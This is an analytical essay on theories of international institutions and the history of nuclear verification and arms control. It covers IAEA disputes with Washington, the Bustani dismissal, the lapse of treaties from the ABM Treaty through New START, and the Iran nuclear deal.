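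Expert staff can weaken a powerful state's reason to stay in an organisation. Malis, Rosendorff and Smith, in *A Political Economy of International Organizations*, model a body like the World Bank, where the staff recommend projects and the members vote on them. One powerful state cares only about a project's political value, the other members care only about its public benefits, and the staff want as many approvals as possible. When the staff know little, they need the powerful state's support and bias their recommendations in its favour. As they become more expert, the other members trust their advice and approve projects without the powerful state's support. The powerful state then gains less from voting and may eventually prefer to leave.

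The assumptions are deliberately extreme, as Malis and colleagues acknowledge, but the result is interesting because it contradicts what reformers usually assume, that a more competent agency is a safer one. In this model, the staff need enough expertise to keep the ordinary members but not so much that they lose the powerful one. The members prefer to give the powerful state a fairly large share of the votes, because the staff are then more willing to propose projects. The Cold War IAEA is a poor test of the model because its director general often left political disputes to the Americans and Soviets, so its growing technical skill did not obviously weaken either country's control.

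Lloyd Gruber's *Ruling the World* (2000) questions whether weaker members gain anything by joining. His premise is that some states can set up a new arrangement without the others, and that doing so removes the old one as an option. Suppose a country gets 5 under the old arrangement, but once its neighbours form a club, it gets 2 outside the club and 3 inside. The country joins voluntarily, although it is 2 worse off than before. Gruber's main cases are European monetary cooperation and the North American Free Trade Agreement.

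Countries that bought American reactors faced a similar choice in the 1960s, when the United States made IAEA safeguards a condition of supply and stopped offering its own inspectors. The export guidelines of the 1970s put many other buyers in the same position. Gruber's argument explains India's behavior less well, because India stayed outside the NPT and accepted the consequences.

### Rivals who agree about everyone else

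In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Coe and Jane Vaynman offer a theory built for the nuclear case, which should explain it better than theories borrowed from trade. They combine two familiar descriptions of the NPT, as a cartel of nuclear powers and as a grand bargain that benefits nearly everyone.

Their argument begins with the damage that the spread of nuclear weapons did to the superpowers' own alliances. France used its bomb to gain independence from the United States, and China's programme was part of its break with Moscow. Each superpower therefore wanted to stop the spread, but not alone. If Washington punished an ally for seeking a bomb while Moscow let its own allies proceed, Washington would bear the burden and Moscow would gain the advantage. Both had to enforce the rule, which was feasible only if most countries complied without being forced.

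Voluntary compliance in turn depended on enforcement. As Hal Brands explains in *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), a country is more willing to give up nuclear weapons if it expects the great powers to stop its rivals from getting them. Compliance and enforcement thus support each other. Coe and Vaynman trace the collusion through the negotiation and enforcement of the treaty. They also find that data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply support their predictions. They conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation, which earlier studies had not found.

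This theory explains why safeguards made little progress while the superpowers competed to supply reactors, and why safeguards grew quickly once the superpowers voted together. It also explains why the treaty's sponsors exempted themselves from its main rule.

Leopoldo Nuti, a historian in the same forum, raises two good objections. He thinks Coe and Vaynman give too little weight to Soviet fears about West Germany and to the growing equality of the two arsenals, which forced both governments to accept the status quo in Europe. He also argues that Cold War aims took priority over non-proliferation when the two conflicted. Pakistan is the clearest example. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said that Washington still objected to its nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being". Such exceptions for useful allies mean that the cartel was, at best, loosely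 enforced.

Nuti's account and the collusion theory may be compatible, since equality and fear of West Germany could be why the superpowers colluded, but they differ on how long the collusion should last. Collusion based on a general fear of new nuclear states could survive a change in relations between the great powers, while collusion based on a particular balance in Europe might not. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, a policy brief from January 2026, warns that competition among the United States, China and Russia is eroding the regime that superpower cooperation once supported. Bell worries about American strength, but if the Quincy brief is right, even a much stronger United States could not maintain the regime without its rivals' help.

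### Why a leader might keep rules it would not write

Most of these theories treat creating an institution and keeping one as much the same decision. In *Equilibrium Trade Regimes*, Carvalho, Monte and Ornelas (2025) separate the two in a formal model. They ask whether the WTO's trading rules can survive the relative decline of the United States, whose share of world output fell from more than 45% after the Second World War to 26% in 2023, when China's was 17%.

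In the model, the largest country decides in each period whether trade runs on rules or on bargaining power. If it is a hegemon, it is so large that smaller countries refuse to deal with it unless rules protect them, so it prefers rules. If it is merely dominant, it can drive hard bargains without losing its trading partners, and it does better in the short run without rules. Scrapping rules is free, but creating them has a cost.

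The model's numerical example has two countries. With rules, each gets 1 per period. Without them, the dominant country gets 1.1 and the other 0.8, so a dominant country that scraps the rules gains 0.1 immediately. In the next period, it has a 45% chance of losing the lead to its rival, a 45% chance of becoming a hegemon and a 10% chance of staying as it is.

Suppose that rebuilding the rules costs 0.5. If the country loses the lead, it will be 0.2 worse off than under rules, and if it becomes a hegemon, it will have to spend 0.5 to restore them. On the other hand, if nothing changes, it will gain another 0.1. Looking just one period ahead, the expected loss is:

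0.45 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.5 − 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.305

That is about three times the immediate gain, so a leader that cares about the future keeps the rules. If rebuilding were free, the expected loss would be only 0.08, and the leader would scrap them.

The cost of rebuilding must therefore be high enough that countries don't drop the rules whenever that suits them and restore them later, but low enough that a hegemon is willing to create them. Leaders must also be patient and expect to lose their position fairly often, because a country that thinks it will stay dominant for a very long time has no reason to protect itself against the next leader. The example's 45% chance is high unless each period lasts for decades, so it illustrates the logic but is of little use for predicting how long the United States will keep any particular rule.

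Carvalho and colleagues agree with Kindleberger that only a hegemon will create a system of rules, but disagree with those who think only a hegemon will maintain one. They also conclude that once the rules have gone, only a hegemon will restore them, even if doing so takes few resources and everyone would benefit overall. One remedy they propose is a lighter set of rules that gives the leading country just enough extra benefit to keep it in. The IAEA's founders did something like this when they reserved Board seats for the most advanced nuclear states.

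The NPT does not fit the model well. Two near-equals created it, but in the model two leaders make rules harder to sustain, because each is tempted to exploit its own power or leave the work to the other. This is probably because trade rules stop a dominant country from using its bargaining power, whereas the NPT let the superpowers keep their bombs. The model better fits the bilateral arms control treaties, under which each government gave up weapons it could have built in exchange for limits on a rival that might later pull ahead.

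### What should happen when the sponsor turns away

The theories imply different outcomes when a sponsor changes its stance toward a body. Most of them deal with sponsors in decline, but the table extends their reasoning to sponsors that stop supporting a body for any reason.

| Account | Expected result | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Hegemonic stability (Kindleberger, Krasner, Gilpin) | The body decays unless another dominant state takes over | Whether one state gains enough to pay alone |
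| Snidal | A few other states can keep it going | Whether they can agree on how to share the cost |
| Keohane | Members keep it if it is still useful | The cost of getting information and agreements another way |
| Ikenberry | The body holds, and the sponsor finds it costly to leave | How many other commitments are tied to it |
| Stone | The sponsor seeks exceptions first, and leaves or sidelines the body if it cannot get them | The sponsor's alternatives outside |
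| Gruber | Reluctant members leave too | Whether staying outside still hurts them |
| Coe and Vaynman | Enforcement weakens, and then voluntary compliance | Whether the great powers still act together |
| Carvalho and colleagues | A leader that expects to lose its lead keeps the rules; if they collapse, only a hegemon restores them | The cost of rebuilding and the turnover of leaders |

The Cold War nuclear cases are better evidence about how regimes begin than about how they survive. They count against the idea that one dominant state is necessary or sufficient, and they favour Coe and Vaynman's explanation of why the NPT took the form it did. They cannot settle most of the disagreements in the table, because neither superpower abandoned the NPT and the United States suspended its participation in the IAEA only briefly in 1982. In the early 1980s arms control stalled, but the two governments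 kept consulting on proliferation. Those consultations are consistent with three explanations. Coe and Vaynman would attribute them to a shared interest in enforcement, Keohane to the value of the information, and Ikenberry to the number of commitments that already depended on the treaty.

The closest thing to a real test of these theories came between 1958 and 1963, when the United States was bypassing the IAEA and the Soviet Union was opposing its safeguards. The agency had effectively lost its two most important backers. It survived, but it did little inspecting until the Soviet Union dropped its opposition. This seems to support the theories centred on power, but Keohane's argument applies only to institutions that have become useful, and the agency was so new that few governments would have missed it. Snidal's argument also gets slight support, because Canada and Japan provided the first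 reactor for the agency to inspect.

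## 1982 to 2003: verification agencies in conflict with Washington

By 1982 losing the IAEA would have hurt many governments, because the NPT and most nuclear exporters relied on it. That September the United States stopped paying its dues and attending meetings over a dispute unrelated to the quality of the agency's inspections.

The quarrel began on 7 June 1981, when Israeli aircraft bombed an Iraqi reactor that was under the agency's safeguards. The agency's members cut off technical assistance to Israel and threatened to suspend its rights in 1982 unless it opened all its nuclear activities to inspection. In a December 1981 paper, American officials wrote that an outright suspension would have compelled the United States to leave the conference and reassess its participation (National Security Archive, 1981).

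### A walkout over one vote

Suspending a member required a two-thirds majority, and the 1982 conference turned down a proposal to do so. On the last afternoon, Iraq instead asked the conference to reject the Israeli delegates' credentials, the documents showing that they represented their government. This required only a simple majority.

The vote was 40 to 40, so the proposal failed. Then the delegate of Madagascar announced that he had been present and wanted to vote yes. The agency's legal director advised that a late vote should count, and the conference president agreed. The United States appealed the ruling and lost by 37 votes to 40, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Forty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1983). The proposal passed by 41 to 40. The Soviet Union voted with Iraq, although it regularly consulted Washington on non-proliferation. The British and Italian delegations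 walked out, and the American delegate left after announcing that his government would reassess its support for the agency.

The vote had very little effect on Israel, which remained a member, and the decision lapsed when the conference closed about an hour later. The American response was more serious. By February 1983 the United States owed the agency $14.5 million, although the agency had enough cash to last until November and no other state had to step in. American laboratories, which did much of the research on better safeguards, were in more immediate danger. *US tries to get back into UN's anti-A-bomb agency* (1983), in The Christian Science Monitor, quoted a congressional source who warned that the laboratories would break up their research teams if no money came by April, which could set the work back six months or more.

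US officials at first hoped to use their absence from the IAEA as leverage. The State Department's *IG on IAEA Reassessment* (1982), a note of a meeting that November, describes the aim as a "change of attitude" among the agency's staff and most of its members. Under Secretary of State Richard Kennedy also wanted to emphasise the American role in safety and other work outside safeguards, which made up 70% of the agency's activities. He was presumably thinking of the developing countries, which valued that work most.

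By January the officials were ready to return to the IAEA. A draft report to President Reagan, attached to the US State Department's *Interagency Group Meeting on IAEA Reassessment* (1983), gives their reasons. They unanimously concluded that safeguards were critical to American security and that no viable alternative existed or could exist soon. They also expected the director general, Hans Blix, and important members to help protect Israel's right to take part.

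Congress had made $10 million of the payment conditional on a certificate from the agency's Board that Israel could participate fully. Israel had never lost its membership, so the certificate only had to confirm what was already true, and some in Washington thought a letter from Blix would be enough. Reagan decided to end the boycott that February, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (5)* (1983). IAEA records show that at the next conference the American delegate threatened another suspension if members rejected Israel's credentials again, and Israel kept its seat.

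American officials could fairly claim that the threat had protected Israel. It did less to keep politics out of the agency, their other stated aim, and one staff member complained that the walkout had caused "much more" politicking. The reasons for returning are close to what Keohane's theory would predict, because the United States, though angry, could not find another inspector. But the agency could pay its bills throughout the five-month boycott, so we can infer little from its survival about how it would have managed a long one.

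### Iraq's hidden programme

While Iraq campaigned against Israel's seat, it was secretly starting to enrich uranium for a bomb. Because it belonged to the NPT, inspectors regularly counted the reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, the main nuclear site near Baghdad, and they found nothing missing. But Iraq did not declare the enrichment equipment it was building there and at other sites, and in practice inspectors went only where a government said it kept nuclear material. The agency could request a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never used this power to look for an undeclared plant.

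American intelligence had also missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme, so American secrecy does not explain the failure to detect it. Iraq was enriching uranium with huge electromagnets, a method that the Manhattan Project had used and that most experts thought obsolete.

Inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear work after an American-led coalition drove Iraq from Kuwait in 1991. In April the UN Security Council gave the IAEA the right to search anywhere in Iraq for nuclear work, and created a Special Commission to deal with chemical and biological weapons and missiles. The United States supplied aerial photographs and other intelligence. In June inspectors photographed trucks carrying the electromagnets away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. In September they found documents on bomb design and spent four days in a Baghdad car park after refusing to give them up. They also learned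 that Iraq had begun a crash programme in 1990 to make a bomb from the reactor fuel that inspectors had been counting.

The IAEA's reputation suffered badly, and some American critics wanted to give its work in Iraq to the Special Commission. But Washington mostly chose to repair the agency. In 1992 the Board confirmed that the IAEA could demand special inspections of undeclared sites, and the agency began to make more use of intelligence from member states.

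Inspectors' samples from North Korea suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted, and in February 1993 Blix showed the Board American satellite pictures of two sites there that seemed to hold hidden waste. North Korea refused a special inspection and announced that it would leave the NPT, though it later suspended its withdrawal. The agency had detected a false declaration with American help, but it could not compel North Korea to open the sites.

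A reform programme that began in 1993 led to the Model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997. A state that adopts it gives the agency more information and wider access than comprehensive safeguards require.

| | Comprehensive safeguards alone | With the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What the state reports | Nuclear material and the plants that handle it | Also uranium mines, fuel-cycle research without nuclear material, manufacture of enrichment equipment and certain exports |
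| Where inspectors go | Mainly agreed points in declared plants | Also any building on a nuclear site, and other places to resolve questions or take samples |
| Notice of wider access | The agency must usually negotiate a special inspection | Normally 24 hours, or two hours for a building on a site that inspectors are already visiting |

Enriching uranium leaves tiny particles on walls and equipment, so the samples can reveal work that an accountant would miss. An inspector can wipe a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory can tell how enriched the particles are. But the protocol is voluntary, so a government with something to hide can decline to adopt it.

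The United States supplied almost 40% of the agency's safeguards budget in 1997, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998), a report by GAO, the auditors of Congress. The agency expected the new system, once fully in place, to cost about as much each year as the old one, after inflation. Other countries had to accept most of the new intrusion. The United States signed its own protocol in 1998 but did not bring it into force until 2009, and it kept the right to exclude places for reasons of national security.

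Iraq's deception strengthened Washington's support for international inspection, because American officials could blame the inspection failure on rules they were able to change and still had no other inspector that most countries would admit.

### A test ban without a treaty in force

The United States was also the leading sponsor of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT). It had stopped its own tests in 1992, and President Clinton pressed for a ban on every nuclear explosion, however small. He signed the treaty on 24 September 1996 with the pen Kennedy had used to sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* recounts. But the treaty could not take effect until all 44 named states with nuclear technology had ratified it.

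On 13 October 1999 the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48. Ratification needed 67 votes in favour. Opponents argued that other countries could hide very small tests, and that the United States might one day have to test its ageing warheads to be sure they worked. Supporters replied that the United States had carried out more tests than any other country, so a ban would preserve its lead. Ikenberry attributes much the same reasoning to the builders of the post-war order.

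The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, therefore exists only as a preparatory commission, and it cannot carry out on-site inspections until the treaty is in force. But the commission had started work in Vienna in March 1997, and its members continued to build the monitoring network. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 293 of the 321 planned stations as certified, along with 14 of 16 laboratories.

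| Type of station | What it detects | Certified | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | Shock waves in the ground | 155 | 170 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound waves in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low-frequency sound in the air | 54 | 60 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases | 73 | 80 |

The stations send their data to Vienna, where analysts try to locate each event and decide whether it was an earthquake or an explosion. Seismic stations can locate an underground blast within hours. Radioactive gas is better proof that the blast was nuclear, but it may take weeks to leak out and drift to a station, and sometimes it never reaches one. The network detected all six of North Korea's tests between 2006 and 2017.

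The United States continued to fund the CTBTO after the Senate's vote, but it fell into arrears in the 2000s and lost its vote in the organisation. The Washington Times (2007) reported that no Americans could work there until Washington paid. American intelligence officials saw this as a loss to themselves, because the CTBTO could put stations in countries such as China, where the United States had no access. In 2016 the United States was contributing about $32 million a year, more than a fifth of the organisation's budget, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2016). More recently it has paid about $29 million, which Congress restricts to the monitoring system.

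Thomas DiNanno, a former State Department official who returned to run its arms control work in 2025, thinks this is a poor bargain. In *America Needs to Rethink Its Commitments to the CTBTO*, he objects that Americans pay for their own stations and subsidise everyone else's, that Russia shut down a station after a failed missile test in 2019, and that China often blocks data. He also points out that fewer tests do not mean fewer weapons. His complaint about data is the strongest, and it shows the harm done by the Senate's vote. Without a treaty in force, the network depends heavily on the goodwill of the 89 countries that host it, only 42 of which have full agreements with the organisation in force. But this supports ratifying the treaty as much as cutting the funding.

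Other members have their own reasons to pay. At a meeting on the treaty, Germany's delegate called the network a "smoke detector" and said it also gives early warning of earthquakes and tsunamis, according to Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*. The organisation had 325 staff at the end of 2025 and a budget of about $139 million. But it collected only 84% of the dues it charged in dollars that year, down from 95% in 2024. Its members also froze the 2026 budget without adjusting for inflation.

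The treaty's legal position has weakened. By September 2026, 179 states had ratified it, but nine of the 44 whose ratification it needs were not among them. One is Russia, which ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023 to match the American position. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) quotes the Russian foreign ministry's complaint that Washington proposed the treaty and then obstructed it. Heinkelmann-Wild predicts that a dominant state's withdrawal will cause this kind of damage by giving others an excuse to abandon their commitments.

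In late 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of secret nuclear tests, which they deny, and said he had told the Defense Department to start testing "on an equal basis". Associated Press' *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026) reports that Russia said it would test only if the United States did so first. Countries have conducted fewer than a dozen nuclear tests since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 before. The test ban treaty probably contributed to this decline, but the largest nuclear powers had already stopped testing or were about to stop when it opened for signature.

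### The removal of José Bustani

Members of the OPCW, the chemical weapons agency in The Hague, had a stake in its treaty, but this gave the agency's head far less protection than might be expected. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became its first director general in 1997, and the members reappointed him by acclamation in 2000 for a second four-year term. On 28 February 2002 the American representative asked him to resign.

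Washington accused Bustani of poor financial management, secrecy and destroying staff morale. Bustani said its motives were political. He had been trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, and he later said that American officials feared this would lead to inspections and weaken their case for war. American officials denied that Iraq was their motive.

In March the United States asked the agency's Executive Council to call for his resignation. The proposal received 17 votes to 5, with 18 abstentions, but needed the support of two-thirds of all council members. Washington then called a special conference of all the treaty's members, where abstentions did not count against a proposal. On 22 April the conference dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, so slightly fewer than half of the governments taking part voted to remove him.

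According to Bustani, the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. He took his case to the International Labour Organization's tribunal for international civil servants. The OPCW argued in its defence that the loss of confidence in him endangered the organisation itself. This was a serious argument, because a director general without the main funder's support may be unable to pay the inspectors. But if the tribunal accepted it, any large contributor could justify a director general's dismissal by threatening to withhold its money.

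In 2003 the ILO Administrative Tribunal ruled for Bustani in *Judgment No. 2232*. The judges found the stated reasons for his dismissal "extremely vague" and held that member states could not dismiss the head of an organisation at will, because this would expose its staff to political pressure. They set aside his dismissal and awarded him his lost pay, €50,000 in moral damages and €5,000 in costs. *The Relevance of Bustani Judgment of the Administrative Tribunal of the ILO* treats the ruling as a victory for the autonomy of international organisations. The victory was limited, since Bustani had not asked for his job back and an Argentine diplomat, Rogelio Pfirter, had held it for a year.

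The members averted a financial crisis at the OPCW by dismissing its director general, a precedent his successors had reason to remember. The organisation kept its members and its largest funder, and went on to verify the destruction of all the chemical weapons its members had declared, finishing with the American stockpile in 2023.

### The IAEA contradicts Washington on Iraq

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, after four years away. The Bush administration claimed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Its public argument relied heavily on Iraq's attempt to buy aluminium tubes, which Washington said were for enriching uranium, and on a report that Iraq had tried to buy uranium in Africa.

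Mohamed ElBaradei, an Egyptian lawyer who had succeeded Blix at the IAEA, told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that his inspectors had found no sign of a revived programme in 218 inspections at 141 sites. They thought the tubes were probably for rockets, as Iraq claimed. They had determined that documents describing a uranium sale by Niger were forgeries, partly by checking them against genuine letters and the names of officials in office at the time. Washington had given them those documents only in February, months after the agency first asked for evidence.

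Vice President Dick Cheney replied on television that ElBaradei was wrong and that the agency had consistently underestimated Iraq. The second charge was fair for the years before 1991, but Cheney ignored the much stronger powers that inspectors had used in Iraq since then, which now let them say more about what was missing. The United States invaded on 20 March.

After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Washington kept the IAEA out of the search for weapons and sent its own team, the Iraq Survey Group. Washington let the agency's inspectors in briefly that June to count nuclear material after looting at Tuwaitha. In 2004 the Survey Group concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it. The IAEA had been right about the programme, but this had not prevented the war or restored its access.

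In 2005 the Bush administration tried to deny ElBaradei a third term. It needed 12 of the Board's 35 members to block him and could not get enough votes, so it dropped its opposition in June. He and the agency shared the Nobel Peace Prize that October. The United States continued to fund the agency after the dispute. According to GAO, in 2022 it contributed $105 million to the agency's regular budget of about $418 million and gave another $31 million in money, experts and other help for safeguards.

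ElBaradei was safer than Bustani partly because of the voting rules. Washington needed two-thirds of the votes cast to remove Bustani, and abstentions didn't count, so 43 governments could avoid offending Washington by abstaining. The IAEA's Board appoints a director general by a two-thirds majority, so governments had to oppose ElBaradei openly to block his reappointment. Many of them, including close American allies, had also opposed the Iraq war and now had evidence that his inspectors were right.

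Washington also needed the IAEA in its next dispute, with Iran. In 2005 the United States was trying to persuade the agency's Board to refer Iran to the Security Council, and its case rested largely on the findings of ElBaradei's inspectors. Removing him for contradicting Washington would have made it easier for Iran to dismiss those findings.

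## 2001 to 2026: the end of the arms control treaties

The Bush administration began leaving US arms control treaties with Russia on 13 December 2001, when it gave notice that it would withdraw from the ABM Treaty, which had limited both countries' missile defences since 1972. Its dispute with the inspectors over Iraq had not yet peaked. By February 2026 no treaty limited the size of either country's nuclear arsenal. The United States stayed in the IAEA throughout, although it bombed Iranian nuclear sites that the agency was supposed to be inspecting.

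### From the ABM Treaty to New START

President Bush said he was withdrawing the United States from the ABM Treaty because it stopped him from building a defence against long-range missiles that terrorists or "rogue states" might one day fire at the country. He did not accuse Russia of cheating. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russian security. The treaty ended six months later, in June 2002. Very little monitoring ended with it, because the two sides had checked each other's compliance by satellite.

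The United States built only a small defence after withdrawing from the treaty. By 2017 it had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to stop long-range missiles, fewer than half the 100 that the treaty had allowed at a single site. The system would still have violated the treaty, which banned any defence of the whole country and did not permit a site in Alaska. Russia responded slowly but at some expense. In 2018 Putin unveiled several new nuclear weapons, including a long-range glider built to evade defences, and presented them as an answer to the American withdrawal.

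The INF Treaty ended in a dispute about cheating. In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a banned range. Russia said the missile, the 9M729, could not fly 500 kilometres and so was legal. It also complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles. Inspections under the treaty had stopped on schedule in 2001, and they might not have settled the matter. When Russia displayed what it said was the missile's launch canister in January 2019, American officials stayed away, saying that nobody can tell a missile's range by looking at it.

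NATO supported the American finding of a Russian violation. The Trump administration gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Trump had also complained that the treaty left China free to build missiles of the banned class. The United States tested a missile of that class sixteen days after the treaty ended. The Russian violation was probably real, but the quick test suggests that Washington welcomed the end of the limit.

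The Open Skies Treaty let its 34 members fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over one another's territory and share the photographs. In May 2020 the United States gave six months' notice that it would leave. It said that Russia had restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border, and had refused one over a military exercise. Several European governments shared these complaints but regretted the decision. They lost more than the United States did, since few of them had good satellites. Russia left in December 2021, after the remaining members declined to promise to withhold their photographs from the United States.

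That left New START, which Presidents Obama and Medvedev had signed in 2010. It allowed each side to deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). Each side could inspect the other up to 18 times a year, and the two exchanged data and notices about their missiles. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

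In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, saying Russia could not let Americans into its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies were seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine. *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now* (Drozdenko, 2026) describes the suspension as an attempt to discourage American aid to Ukraine. The treaty had a clause for withdrawal but none for suspension, so Washington called the move legally invalid. Russia promised to keep to the treaty's limits but stopped sending data, and the United States then withheld its own.

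The loss of monitoring soon made it harder to judge Russia's compliance. The American compliance report for 2024 could conclude only that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and may have slightly exceeded it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. With inspectors and data, Washington would have had much better grounds for accusing Russia of a violation or for dropping the matter.

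New START expired on 5 February 2026 without either country withdrawing. Its terms allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two countries had used in 2021. The expiry also ended their joint commission. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit group, warns that without the commission and the exchange of information, each country is more likely to plan for the worst.

### What has replaced New START

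Nothing has replaced the treaty as of December 2026. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to its main limits for another year, without verification. Fakti.bg's *Reuters* reports that he would do so only if the United States did the same and avoided upsetting the balance, in particular by building up its missile defences. Trump said the idea sounded good but never formally accepted it.

Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official who had criticised the test ban organisation, gave the American reason the day after New START expired. RFE/RL quotes him as calling a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026". The concern is reasonable, since China's arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600. But the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, and another year of limits would not have prevented negotiations with China. Putin's condition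 on missile defence was probably harder for Trump to accept, because he was planning a national missile shield, the Golden Dome.

American and Russian officials discussed the treaty's expiry in Abu Dhabi in early February, and the Kremlin said both sides saw the need to start talks soon. They met again in Geneva on 23 February, and the Americans planned to meet Chinese officials there the next day. At a Washington think tank that month, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw said the United States had proposed multilateral talks on "strategic stability", according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.

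The governments disagree about who should take part. The United States wants China included, and Russia wants the British and French arsenals to count. Kang explains in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* that China wants the United States and Russia to make deep cuts before it accepts any limit.

On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen for 80 minutes. They declared that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, and Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The five recognised nuclear powers have held a similar dialogue since 2010, and Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*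 (2026) says it has produced no tangible results. The day after the summit, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said there were no grounds yet for early disarmament talks, RT reported.

### Leaving is easier than returning

Most arms control agreements have an exit clause like the NPT's, which lets a member withdraw when it decides that "extraordinary events" require it, and no court reviews that decision.

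| Agreement | Notice a member must give | American position |
|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Six months, naming the extraordinary events | Left in June 2002 |
| INF Treaty | Six months, naming the extraordinary events | Left in August 2019 |
| Open Skies Treaty | Six months | Left in November 2020 |
| New START | Three months, naming the extraordinary events | Stayed until it expired in February 2026 |
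| Iran nuclear deal | None | Left in May 2018 |
| NPT | Three months, naming the extraordinary events | Still a member |
| IAEA Statute | Written notice, with no waiting period | Still a member |

A government can leave the IAEA or the NPT at least as quickly as it could leave the ABM Treaty, so exit clauses do not explain which arrangements survived.

American law also does little to stop a president from leaving a treaty. The Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to make a treaty, but does not mention leaving one. When President Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued him. In 1979 the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding whether Carter had acted legally. A federal judge also dismissed a suit by 32 members of the House over the withdrawal from the ABM Treaty.

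In 2019 Congress passed a law requiring 120 days' warning before the United States gave notice that it was leaving the Open Skies Treaty. The Trump administration gave notice without waiting, and the Justice Department concluded that the law was unconstitutional. In 2023 Congress went further and barred presidents from leaving NATO without either a two-thirds vote in the Senate or an act of Congress. No president has tested that law, so the limits of the president's power to leave treaties remain unsettled. In practice, though, presidents have left arms control treaties on their own authority.

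A president who wants to rejoin a treaty usually needs 67 votes in the Senate again. Law professor Jean Galbraith argues that a president may rejoin under the Senate's original consent, but this helps only if the treaty still exists. A treaty between two countries ends when one leaves, so they have to negotiate a new one, and by then either may have weapons that the old treaty banned.

Even Open Skies, which still existed, proved hard to rejoin. Joe Biden had criticised Trump's withdrawal, but in May 2021 his administration told Russia that it would stay out because of Russian violations. By then the Air Force was retiring the two aircraft it had used for the flights. In the trade model of Carvalho and colleagues, leaders have a reason to keep inconvenient rules if those rules would be hard to rebuild. The presidents who left these treaties seem to have given this little weight, perhaps because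 they did not expect to want the limits back.

### The Iran deal

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was even easier to leave, because it was a political commitment, not a treaty. The Obama administration had little hope of winning the 67 Senate votes a treaty would have needed. Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium in the usual chemical form. It also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol and accept extra monitoring. In return, the others lifted sanctions.

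The UN Security Council endorsed the deal and added an unusual penalty. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing that vote, but could not use its veto to prevent their return. This was close to what Baruch had wanted in 1946.

On 8 May 2018 Trump announced that the United States would leave the Iran nuclear deal and reimpose its own sanctions. He objected that the limits on enrichment would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its conduct in the region. The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran kept to them for about another year, while European governments tried to protect Iran's trade. European firms were too afraid of American penalties to cooperate, and Iran began to exceed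 the limits in 2019. In February 2021 it stopped the IAEA's extra monitoring under the deal.

The United States lost some legal power by leaving the Iran nuclear deal. In August 2020 it tried to bring back UN sanctions, but 13 of the 15 members of the Security Council objected that a state outside the deal could not use its procedures. Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, used the same procedure successfully in September 2025. That month the American delegate told the IAEA's Board that Iran was not implementing its commitments under the deal (U.S. government, *U.S. Statement*, 2025). The claim was true, but the United States had abandoned its own commitments seven years earlier.

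IAEA inspectors stayed in Iran after 2018 because the NPT required their basic inspections regardless of the deal. They kept counting declared uranium and asking about uranium traces at places Iran had never declared. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement over those traces. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States soon joined. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating.

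The agency estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. If all of it were enriched to 60%, it would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten of the agency's significant quantities. Inspectors believe that over 200 kilograms are at one site, but they have not been able to check.

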